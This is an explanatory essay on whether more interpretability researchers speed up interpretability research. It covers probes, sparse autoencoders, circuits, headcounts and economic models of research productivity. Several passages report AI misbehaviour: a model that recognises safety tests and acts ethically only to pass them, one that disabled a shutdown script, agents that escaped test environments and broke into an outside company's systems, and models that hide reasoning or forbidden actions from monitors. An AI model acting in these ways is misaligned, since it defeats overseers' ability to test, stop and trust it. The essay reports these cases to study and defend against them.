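# Does adding interpretability researchers speed up interpretability research?

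## What do interpretability researchers do, and how many are there?

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained AI model's behaviour by studying the model's internal workings. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the trained model follows. Training encodes those rules in billions of numbers, and reading the numbers directly reveals almost nothing about how the model works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to identify the internal parts and computations that produce a behaviour.

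*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the work now called mechanistic interpretability back to the 1980s, and to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 plotted how the internal state of a small network changed as it processed a sentence word by word. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what an image-recognition network had learned, and found edges in the early layers and more complicated patterns in the deeper ones. The label "mechanistic interpretability" took hold later, as separate groups working on language and on images began to converge, and most of the work now given that label dates from 2020 or after.

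The number of people doing this work has grown quickly since then. Nobody seems to have directly measured whether progress grows along with it. To estimate that, we need some idea of what interpretability researchers produce and how many of them there are.

### Probes, features and circuits

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers, each of which changes it. The numbers at any point are called the model's activations. Many are the outputs of neurons, which are small units of arithmetic.

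A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on this activity. For example, to study sentence length, one of the properties examined in early probing work, the researcher feeds the model several thousand sentences, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier to tell long sentences from short ones using only the recorded numbers. The researcher then tests the classifier on new sentences. If it does well, the layer carries information about length, but the model may not use that information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causes. A powerful classifier may also learn the task with little help from the model, so careful researchers train the same probe on meaningless labels and check that it fails.

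Researchers have to choose a concept before they can probe for it, but they can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing one. An SAE is a small network that splits a model's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. The researcher then works out what each feature stands for. SAEs are useful because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models store concepts as combinations of neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 active together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons give only three such pairs, but 512 neurons give 130,816. Researchers found a combination that stood for God in a real but deliberately simple model with 512 neurons.

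In symbols, if $x$ is the list of activations, the SAE approximates it as

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction (the feature) and each $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both the error in the approximation and the total amount of feature activity, so for any given input nearly all the $f_i$ come out as zero. A feature for God would be a direction whose $f_i$ is large on passages about God and close to zero elsewhere. The method has well-known faults, which Barez and colleagues catalogue: some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and a second training run from a different random start can produce a different set.

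Some researchers now doubt that SAEs are necessary. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, went back to Inception v1, an early image-recognition model with a neuron that responds to both cars and cats. In a post that drew wide attention in October 2026, Cammarata argued that the neuron had been misread and actually detects a V shape that cars and cats share. Newsroom America's article on the post, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), includes objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings.

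*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), also summarises Goodfire's results for language models. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. This shows that few neurons matter at any moment, but not that people can understand what those neurons do. Goodfire's better evidence that people can is that most neurons seem to have a single role, and that machine-written descriptions of neurons predict when they fire. Nobody outside the big AI companies knows whether these results hold for models with secret designs. If they do, a step that has taken up much of the field's labour will take less work.

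A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a particular computation. The usual introductory example involves attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Suppose a story has introduced Marta Quill, and the word "Marta" has just appeared again. A "previous-token head" has already marked the position of "Quill" as following "Marta". In a later layer, an "induction head" finds "Quill" by matching the current word against such marks, and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. Barez and colleagues list induction heads among the early results on language models, along with circuits for modular arithmetic and for identifying the indirect object of a sentence.

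Some newer work produces results in ordinary prose. For example, Anthropic has trained its language model Claude to translate its own internal activity into text.

### From a question to a write-up

Sharkey and colleagues describe the core of a reverse-engineering project as a loop. The researcher breaks the network into parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests it. If the test fails, the researcher has to change either the hypothesis or the way the network is divided. Researchers can also take a shorter route by starting with a concept and looking for the parts of the network that correspond to it, for example with a probe.

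A researcher first chooses a question. Research taste, the ability to pick questions worth pursuing and to tell a sound result from a misleading one, matters most at this stage and when the results are interpreted. The researcher also needs a model whose internals are accessible. Researchers outside AI companies mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, while company staff can also study models whose parameters their company keeps private. The researcher then runs experiments, which involve building a set of inputs, recording activations, training a probe or an SAE, and looking for components whose activity tracks the behaviour being studied. Much of this work is programming.

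Researchers use a causal test to check whether a pattern they have found explains the model's behaviour. For Marta Quill, the researcher can disable the previous-token head, or replace its output with the output it gives on a story about someone else. If the proposed circuit is right, the model should stop favouring "Quill", and disabling an unrelated head should make little difference. If the model still predicts "Quill", some other part of the network is producing the prediction, at least as a backup, and the researcher has more work to do. Finally, the researcher writes up the results, often including code so that others can repeat the work.

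A small project from October 2026 went through most of these stages. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built on the Jacobian lens, a tool that Anthropic's interpretability team had already published. The lens reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers by averaging many measurements of how small changes in internal activity affect the output. The original version gave every position in the text equal weight, although some contributed mostly noise. Kola Ayonrinde, who led the project as a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme, sorted the activations into clusters, fitted a separate lens to each, and combined the lenses with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly removed the bad clusters. In the project's own tests, the new version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, and the code is public.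 Anthropic describes the notes in this series as preliminary results, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The project is a useful example because so much research consists of improvements on this scale.

### The 122

Researchers are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one. The most detailed public count that covers interpretability is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It lists about 70 organisations in technical AI safety (research that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) and gives each a category and a number of FTEs. The total is 629 FTEs, corrected from 645 after a reader noticed that one organisation appeared twice. Of these, 604 belong to organisations still active in 2025.

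Ten of the entries have the category "interpretability". Anthropic has 40 FTEs, Goodfire 29, Transluce 15, David Bau's university group 12, Timaeus 8, Max Tegmark's group 5, Tilde 5, Guide Labs 4, and Simplex and Decode Research 2 each. Together they have 122 FTEs, about a fifth of the active total. More than half of the 122 are at Anthropic and Goodfire.

The figure is less exact than it looks, because McAleese checked team pages, LinkedIn and published work and then made what he describes as an intuitive guess for each organisation. Readers who knew particular organisations tended to find the guesses low. One said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table lists 30. Another, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, counted about 18 technical staff there, compared with 10 in the table.

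A bigger difficulty is that McAleese gives each organisation only one category. All of Google DeepMind is under "misc", so the 122 leaves out its mechanistic interpretability team, one of the best known in the field. Eight people signed that team's statement of direction, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Apollo Research is under "evals", meaning tests of what models can and will do, yet *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists Apollo as the employer of six of its authors. One of them, Bilal Chughtai, was among the eight DeepMind signatories by the end of the same year, and an interpretability researcher could make that move without being counted at either organisation.

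The total also includes people who do work other than interpretability. Transluce accounts for 15 of the total, but it also investigates incidents and evaluates models. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a plan to send staff to OpenAI for six weeks to examine that company's alignment evaluations. Anthropic has a single entry of 40 for the whole company, which also does other kinds of safety research.

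The count covers universities least well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors, of whom at most 11 belonged to the ten organisations, even if every MIT author is counted as part of Tegmark's group. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, of whom only Belinda Li lists any of the ten, giving both MIT and Anthropic as affiliations. Author lists are an imperfect measure of who works in the field, and several of the survey's senior authors spend most of their time on other subjects. But the count misses most contributors to these two broad reviews, so it probably misses a good part of the field.

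One commenter noted that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen with each revision, and thought the 2025 total for safety research might therefore be 50 to 100% too low. Applying the same correction to interpretability alone would raise the count from 122 to between 183 and 244. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a change in his method, so the correction may be too large. On the other hand, it is based on safety research as a whole and may be too small for interpretability, which has an unusually large academic side. A figure of around 200 for late 2025 seems more believable than 122, though the evidence is too weak to give a precise number.

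### How fast the number has grown

McAleese fits growth of 21% a year to FTEs across technical AI safety, and 24% a year to the number of organisations. He had no historical staff lists, so he gave each organisation its 2025 size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in 2010. The FTE curve therefore rises only when a new organisation opens, and its growth rate contains very little information about hiring. In his 2022 count, he instead assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew evenly to its present size.

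The choice matters a great deal for a field this young. Here are both rules applied to the ten interpretability organisations:

| Year | 2025 staff counted from the founding year | Even growth from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 1 |
| 2022 | 57 | 13 |
| 2023 | 65 | 29 |
| 2024 | 122 | 53 |
| 2025 | 122 | 122 |

From the same staff list, the left-hand rule gives growth of about 29% a year between 2022 and 2025, while the right-hand rule gives an average of about 110%. Neither column is accurate, since Anthropic did not start with 40 interpretability researchers and presumably started with more than one. Both rules also imply that there were no interpretability researchers in 2020, the year Chris Olah and colleagues launched the "Circuits" research programme that much of the present field grew out of. Dividing progress by growth in researchers therefore means dividing by a very uncertain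 number.

### Counts from 2026

Only fragmentary figures exist for 2026, and those for Goodfire are typical. The job site TrueUp lists 40 employees, Simplify lists between 51 and 200, and Built In's *Goodfire* page still lists 9. Goodfire's own website mentions researchers, engineers and builders but gives no number. The company has almost certainly grown since McAleese put it at 29 people. It is harder to tell how much of that growth is in research, because 13 of the 23 vacancies on TrueUp were in marketing, sales, operations and personnel.

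Attendance at meetings gives a much larger number than 122. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, a proposal for a third workshop on the subject, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that the previous one drew over 600 people at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Many of them will have been students or curious researchers from neighbouring areas, so attendance is a better measure of how many people have some interest in the field than of how many work in it. All of this is consistent with a few hundred full-time researchers at the end of 2026, but also with quite a wide range of other numbers.

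### Heads, hours and papers

Even a perfect headcount would be a loose measure of research effort. Team pages list people, not hours, so an estimate based on them can easily count a professor who teaches for half the week as a full-time researcher, and it misses an engineer elsewhere who does interpretability one day a week. People's work also changes while their job titles stay the same. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term project of fully explaining how models work, and now puts much of its effort into monitoring models for misbehaviour and finding out why particular incidents happened. This work is still interpretability, but it leaves the team fewer hours for the kind of research that the field's early papers described.

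The count also doesn't reflect seniority, so the head of a team and someone three months into the subject are each one FTE. Fellows like Ayonrinde may not appear on a staff list at all, although their projects also take up some of a senior researcher's week, and fellowship programmes bring in a new group every year.

Output is even more uneven. Lotka's law is an old rule of thumb that the number of authors with $n$ papers falls roughly as $1/n^2$. If this held exactly, about 61 of every 100 authors would publish a single paper and about 6 would publish ten or more. A field with a similar distribution could gain thirty newcomers and still publish less if two prolific people left in the same year.

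## What would count as progress, and has it kept pace with the number of researchers?

Interpretability is thriving by the simplest measure of output, the number of papers. The reference list in the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues is about 50 pages long. Many of those references come from neighbouring subjects, but a few hundred full-time researchers clearly publish more than the handful who started the field.

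It is harder to say whether researchers also understand more. One could measure progress by papers and citations, scores on shared benchmarks, uses in real safety work, or how close researchers have come to the original aim of fully explaining a model. These four measures suggest quite different amounts of progress over the last few years, and adding researchers can raise all four without adding any understanding.

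### Papers and citations

A paper count gives the same weight to the discovery of induction heads as to a small variation on a known probe. It also leaves out the large amount of work in this field that never becomes a paper. In their overview of methods, Barez and colleagues use one colour for formally published work and another for work without peer review. Several of the most discussed documents of the past year, including Google DeepMind's statement of direction, are web posts.

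More researchers will write more papers almost regardless of what they find, because students and fellows need publications to get their next position. Counting citations may help, since trivial papers should attract few of them, but citation counts also rise with the size of the field. Suppose the field publishes 100 papers in each of two years, and each paper in the second year cites ten from the first. The first-year papers then get ten citations each on average. If the field instead publishes 200 papers in the second year, the same first-year papers get an average of 20 citations each. A paper also keeps its citations if it turns out to be wrong.

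### Benchmark scores

A benchmark sets every method the same task and scores the results by the same rule, so it can show that a method fails. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, has two parts. One tests how well a method finds the components and connections that a model relies on for a task. The other tests how well a method finds where the model holds an intermediate quantity, such as the carried digit in a sum. In the second part, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons, which was disappointing because the field had put so much work into them.

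Benchmarks like this depend on tasks simple enough that someone has a good idea of the right answer. A method can do well on them and still be little help in understanding an AI agent that has spent three hours working on someone's code.

Adding researchers can raise the top score through luck alone. Suppose many teams enter equally good methods, and their scores differ only by chance, following a bell curve. With 10 entries, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the methods' true level. With 100 entries, it will be about 2.5 above, even though no method has improved. Retesting the winner on fresh data would remove this effect.

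Teams can also spend a long time improving the wrong number. According to Nanda and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this with SAEs in 2024. Researchers compared SAE designs by the error each left for a given number of active features, and new designs reduced that error. But nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team thinks it learned little about whether SAEs were useful in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper on SAEs. It learned much more by trying SAEs on practical tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing, although SAEs were good at finding things nobody was looking for.

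### Uses in safety work

A more demanding standard is whether people responsible for the safety of real models get something from interpretability that they could not easily get otherwise. Nanda and colleagues open with a case from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations (a "steering vector") that corresponded to recognising a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The correction was only partial, but without it the company might have accepted the zero as accurate.

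Anthropic has since built a more general tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn a list of activations into a passage of text, and the other learns to turn the text back into the activations:

$$\text{activations} \rightarrow \text{text} \rightarrow \text{reconstructed activations}$$

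Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction matches the original, so the text has to carry information about the model's internal state. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these texts revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so anywhere in its output. Because training doesn't reward the text for being true, the text may contain mistakes, so the researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods.

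The number of such uses is a weak measure of how well researchers understand models. Lindsey's team had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5, and made its steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Some successes don't involve a model's internals. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which could look like self-preservation. They read the model's written reasoning, found that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions, and added a line to the prompt giving shutdown absolute priority. The model then complied every time. Interpretability researchers did this work, but whether it counts as a use of interpretability depends on how the term is defined.

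A company that hires more interpretability staff will probably find more places to use their methods. A fair count of these uses would include only the cases in which looking inside a model revealed something that easier methods had missed, so someone would have to try the easier methods first.

A measure of progress would also have to include the occasions when nobody used interpretability. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. James Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of interpretability in either the 91-page report on the incident by the evaluation group METR and or OpenAI's 51-page report. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either, so the omission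 partly reflects a lack of access. Even so, people have long wanted interpretability tools for incidents like this one.

### Closeness to a full explanation

The original aim went well beyond audits. In a 2021 passage that testingthewaters quotes, Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared the job to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped researchers could then anticipate safety problems in models not yet built. Measuring how close researchers are to this aim would probably best match what most people mean by understanding a model, but nobody has agreed on a unit for it.

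Estimates of how much people understand about models differ widely. Jacob Hilton estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, in which about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. (The audits count a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate items.) Both estimates could be roughly right, because describing what makes a neuron fire is much easier than explaining how thousands of neurons together produce a decision.

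The share of neurons or features with a description can be a misleading measure of progress, because a larger workforce can raise it even if the descriptions do not help anyone predict what the model will do. The descriptions may also be unstable. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapped the features of the same model and got different results, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

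### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues announced that the team he leads had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. It had moved to what they call pragmatic interpretability, which means working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and using whatever methods work. Robert Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had introduced an earlier interview with Nanda by saying that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and that Nanda now considered its most ambitious vision "probably dead".

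Part of the reason was disappointment with the results of ambitious work, including the team's own. Models spread concepts across several layers and many neurons. SAEs leave an error that does not appear to be going away. When a researcher disables a component, other parts of the model often take over its function, which makes the causal tests that circuit research depends on harder to interpret. A typical circuit also explains only one short prediction, while a modern AI agent writes pages of reasoning, choosing each word partly at random, and uses outside tools.

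More encouragingly, newer models do things worth investigating that earlier models did not, such as recognising tests or gaming their rewards. Researchers have also become better at training a chosen flaw into a model, which gives them a known answer to look for.

The team proposes tracking progress with what it calls proxy tasks. A researcher starts from a long-term goal, such as ensuring that future models don't behave differently when tested. Nobody can study future models, so the researcher picks a task with a measurable result on a present-day model, such as suppressing its recognition that it is being tested. The task is good if success would change the researcher's mind about how close the goal is. Proxy tasks can also measure understanding. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to find it.

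Projects that begin from curiosity should get a fixed period, ideally two weeks, before the researcher assesses progress. A project that never leads to a proxy task should usually end. Researchers should try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only when those fail.

Nanda and colleagues think the marginal researcher, meaning the next person to join the field, is more likely to make a difference by working on proxy tasks with modern models than by attempting full reverse-engineering. They still consider full reverse-engineering one reasonable bet among several and do not want everyone to stop pursuing it.

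Proxy tasks can be gamed, as benchmarks can, and the team acknowledges this. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss every model that lies without writing this. The more people work on a task, the sooner someone will find such a shortcut. The team proposes that researchers keep trying to break their own tasks and replace a task once a better score no longer means progress toward the goal.

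The strategy has had a mixed reception. One reader, commenting on the post by Nanda and colleagues, thought that planning for impact steers people away from deep discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin working only on ideas that would be useful within ten years. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest, incremental steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to scoring interpretability on practical tasks. It argues that interpretability takes a lot of resources, and that if it has to compete on these tasks with methods that take few, the work that survives may not teach anyone how models function. That is a serious problem if understanding becomes useful only after many years. But the SAE episode shows what can happen without practical tests, and the proxy tasks at least gave DeepMind's team a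 reason to change its mind.

Lindsey takes a position in between. According to Nanda and colleagues, he finds objective tasks valuable as a last check but not very helpful before that. Christina Lu led a project under Lindsey's supervision that began with the question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The team tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that a single direction in the model's activity seemed to correspond to the character. The team asked only afterwards whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to manipulate. A two-week limit might have ended the project before the team found anything.

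### Anthropic's priorities and the 2027 goal

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's team explained a similar change. In the update of December 3, 2026, Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now gives much more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

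Events outside the team account for much of the change. Most monitoring of AI models is "black-box", meaning it relies on a model's actions and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

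Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier than explaining the whole mechanism. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. They can catch problems that black-box monitoring may miss, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a more ambitious target of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He hoped the field could succeed before AI systems became overwhelmingly powerful.

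At the start of December 2026, Anthropic has not reached this goal. It has a year left if "by 2027" means by the end of that year, and less than a month if it means by the start. Detection works in some cases, but it is far from established that it works "reliably" or finds "most" problems. To know whether a tool finds most problems, researchers need to know how many there are. They can count flaws they deliberately trained into a model, but not natural ones that nobody has noticed.

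False alarms make reliability even harder to achieve. A hypothetical monitor might catch 90% of serious misbehaviour and wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations. If 100 conversations in a million involved serious misbehaviour, it would catch 90 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. Any monitor that looks for rare events has to deal with this problem. *Technical primer* (2026), which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the day before Lindsey's update, notes that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

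### How much of this was due to headcount?

On a favourable reading, the larger field tried many ideas at once, and some of them worked. Five years ago nobody was using a model's internals to correct a pre-release safety test or to monitor a commercial model in service. The field also abandoned weak ideas fairly quickly. *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023, and by the end of 2025 one of the leading teams had tested SAEs on practical tasks, made them a lower priority and publicly explained why. With a tenth of the people, this might have taken much longer.

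The same facts also support an unfavourable view. Hundreds of people joined a project to reverse-engineer neural networks, and two of its best-known teams have now turned most of their attention elsewhere. Another commenter on DeepMind's post called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of following a few admired researchers. If Cammarata is right, the outcome is even worse, because the field spent years trying to separate concepts that models mostly had not packed together. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the best-known circuit thought to show a model packing unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, and knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. Adding researchers does little to speed up a field if they all accept the same mistaken example.

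The evidence so far makes the favourable account more convincing for practical tools and the unfavourable one more convincing for full explanation. Neither account shows how much adding researchers increases progress. Measuring that would require knowing what a smaller field would have achieved over the same years with the same models and computers.

A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose that over some period the number of researchers $N$ and the amount of compute $C$ both quadrupled, while progress, by some agreed measure, grew eightfold. If progress is proportional to $N^a C^b$, then

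$$4^a \times 4^b = 8, \quad \text{so} \quad a + b = 1.5$$

The data fit $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, which would attribute all the progress to researchers, and fit $a = 0$ and $b = 1.5$, which would attribute none of it to them, equally well. More years of data will not help if the number of researchers and the amount of compute keep growing together. Funding also grew, methods improved, and the models themselves changed.

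Changes in the models may matter more than one would expect. Cammarata retrained Inception v1, an old image-recognition network, with design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn, and kept its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. This is an enormous advance by the fourth measure, even though the design improvements weren't made for the sake of interpretability.

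In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of language model neurons interpretable by its most generous standard. Cammarata's figure for Qwen3-32B is around 90%, but the model, the tools and the standard all differ, so no one can tell how much of the rise came from additional researchers.

The success with Claude Sonnet 4.5 also depended on the model, because the researchers needed one that recognised tests so readily. The natural language autoencoders consist of copies of the model they explain, so better models may well produce better explanations with no extra staff. Both projects also needed people with the right skills, and a bigger field is more likely to have them. This benefit of headcount is real, but it is very hard to separate from the benefit of better models.

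Progress can also cause growth in the field, because promising results attract money and people. Astral Codex Ten describes tens of millions of dollars going into the field while hopes were high, before the field's methods ran into trouble on real language models. The number of researchers would then grow alongside early progress even if the newcomers contributed nothing to it. Researchers' own impressions don't settle much either. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of January 2024, Olah, Carter and colleagues reported that growth had given their team more bandwidth. That is believable, and it is about as close to direct testimony on the subject as anyone has published, but a team can pursue more projects without making more progress.

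A better test would compare two similar fields, only one of which had gained or lost researchers for reasons unrelated to how well its research was going. Interpretability has had no such change, but several older sciences have.

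## What do economics and other sciences show about adding researchers to a field?

Economists have worked on this question for decades, because new ideas are one of the main sources of economic growth. Most start from the same equation for the speed of research, which separates how much researchers get in each other's way from how much past discoveries help with the next one. Economists have also studied a few sciences that suddenly gained researchers.

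### The standard model

The usual form of the equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta \, L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

The left side is the rate of progress, $L$ is the number of researchers, $A$ is the amount people already know, and $\theta$ is a constant. The economist Charles Jones used an equation of this kind in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews ways of fitting it to data, and notes that economists have since applied it to particular technologies, including computer hardware and medicine.

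The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. $\lambda$ falls below 1 if researchers repeat each other's work, as when two teams train the same probe on the same model without knowing about each other. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

The 122 interpretability researchers in the 2025 count make a convenient example. Suppose their number doubles to 244 while knowledge, compute and everything else stay the same. Progress then speeds up by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$:

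| $\lambda$ | Speed of progress with 244 people (122 people = 1) | What the second 122 add, compared with the first 122 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 41% |

The first newcomer adds $\lambda$ times as much as the average researcher already in the field, so half as much if $\lambda$ is 0.5. When $\lambda$ is below 1, each later newcomer adds slightly less than the one before.

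Nobody knows which row is right, even for fields with much better data. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), a well-known study of research productivity, uses 1 as its main assumption. The 2017 working-paper version uses 0.75 as a check and describes an adjustment equivalent to 0.5 as extreme. Bloom and colleagues also mention that Michael Kremer has considered values above 1, since people in a larger network may help each other. But *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pools the published estimates, and Erdil and colleagues interpret the result as fairly strong diminishing returns.

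Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication if a field tries to double its research within a year than if it expands gradually. Interpretability has grown quickly, so its short-run $\lambda$ may be lower than it would be if the same people had arrived over two decades.

The other exponent, $\phi$ (phi), describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If $\phi$ is positive, knowing more makes further progress faster. Kola Ayonrinde could improve the Jacobian lens, for example, because others had already built and published it. If $\phi$ is negative, progress slows as knowledge grows, usually because researchers made the easy discoveries first. Both effects can occur in the same field, and $\phi$ measures their net effect.

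Economists usually measure progress by percentage growth, so they may say that ideas have become harder to find even when past discoveries have made researchers faster. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.5 and the stock of knowledge quadruples. The same researchers now add to it twice as fast, because $4^{0.5} = 2$. But the stock is four times as large, so its percentage growth has halved. A constant number of researchers can keep percentage growth steady only if $\phi$ is exactly 1.

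For some purposes $\phi$ doesn't matter. Suppose a field with a fixed number of researchers wants to get from its present knowledge $A_0$ to some goal $A_1$. Rearranging the equation and adding up over the time $t$ that this takes gives

$$\int_{A_0}^{A_1} \frac{dA}{A^{\phi}} = \theta \, L^{\lambda} \, t$$

The left side depends only on the start and the goal, so $L^{\lambda} t$ is the same for a field of any size. If 122 people would need ten years to reach the goal, 244 people would need 5 years when $\lambda$ is 1, 5.9 years when it is 0.75, and 7.1 years when it is 0.5. These figures hold for any value of $\phi$, although $\phi$ helps determine whether 122 people would need ten years or a hundred.

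The duplication parameter, $\lambda$, is also useful for a field with no agreed unit of progress because it doesn't depend on the scale used to measure knowledge. For instance, switching from the number of things explained to its logarithm changes $\phi$ but not $\lambda$.

$\lambda$ is very hard to estimate. Erdil and colleagues find that in many datasets, including the number of researchers (or any other measure of effort) in the equation does not significantly improve its fit. These data are consistent with $\lambda = 0$, which would mean that researchers have no effect, but it is more likely that the data are noisy and the measures of effort are wrong.

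Counting a field's researchers can mismeasure the effort behind its progress. The chess program Stockfish became more efficient fairly steadily from 2013, then jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. A count of chess programmers would miss most of the work that made the jump possible. It is also unclear whether to count only the people working on the best chess engines or everyone working on game-playing programs. The choice matters most in new fields, where a narrow count often starts near zero and grows much faster than a broad one.

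This problem is acute in interpretability. A crude estimate of the returns to research is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. The two ways of reconstructing interpretability's past headcount give growth of 29% and 110% a year, so for the same growth in output, the two estimates of returns would differ by a factor of nearly four.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

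Bloom and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by studying technologies with long records. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of college graduates, so spending on equipment raises the count, and researchers who earn less count for less.

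The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", the source of these figures, also finds declines for corn, soybeans, wheat, cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the companies it covers. In the working paper's summary, the only measure that doesn't show a decline is one of the two for cotton.

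The exact numbers depend on whose spending one counts. For chips, the most conservative measure gives a fall by a factor of 8. Counting only Intel and AMD, two leading chip makers, gives a factor of 352, mostly because Intel was tiny in 1971. Here again, a narrow count grew much faster than a broad one.

The main calculation assumes that $\lambda$ is 1, so that at any given moment twice as many researchers would produce twice the growth. The results therefore don't show that extra researchers achieve little. The decline in research productivity comes from $\phi$, which reflects that each percentage point of improvement takes more work than the last. By this measure, chips are among the easier technologies to improve. The working paper's figures imply a $\phi$ of about 0.8 for chips and about −2.4 for the whole economy. Research productivity in chips still fell a long way because a large number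 of researchers had already improved the technology so much.

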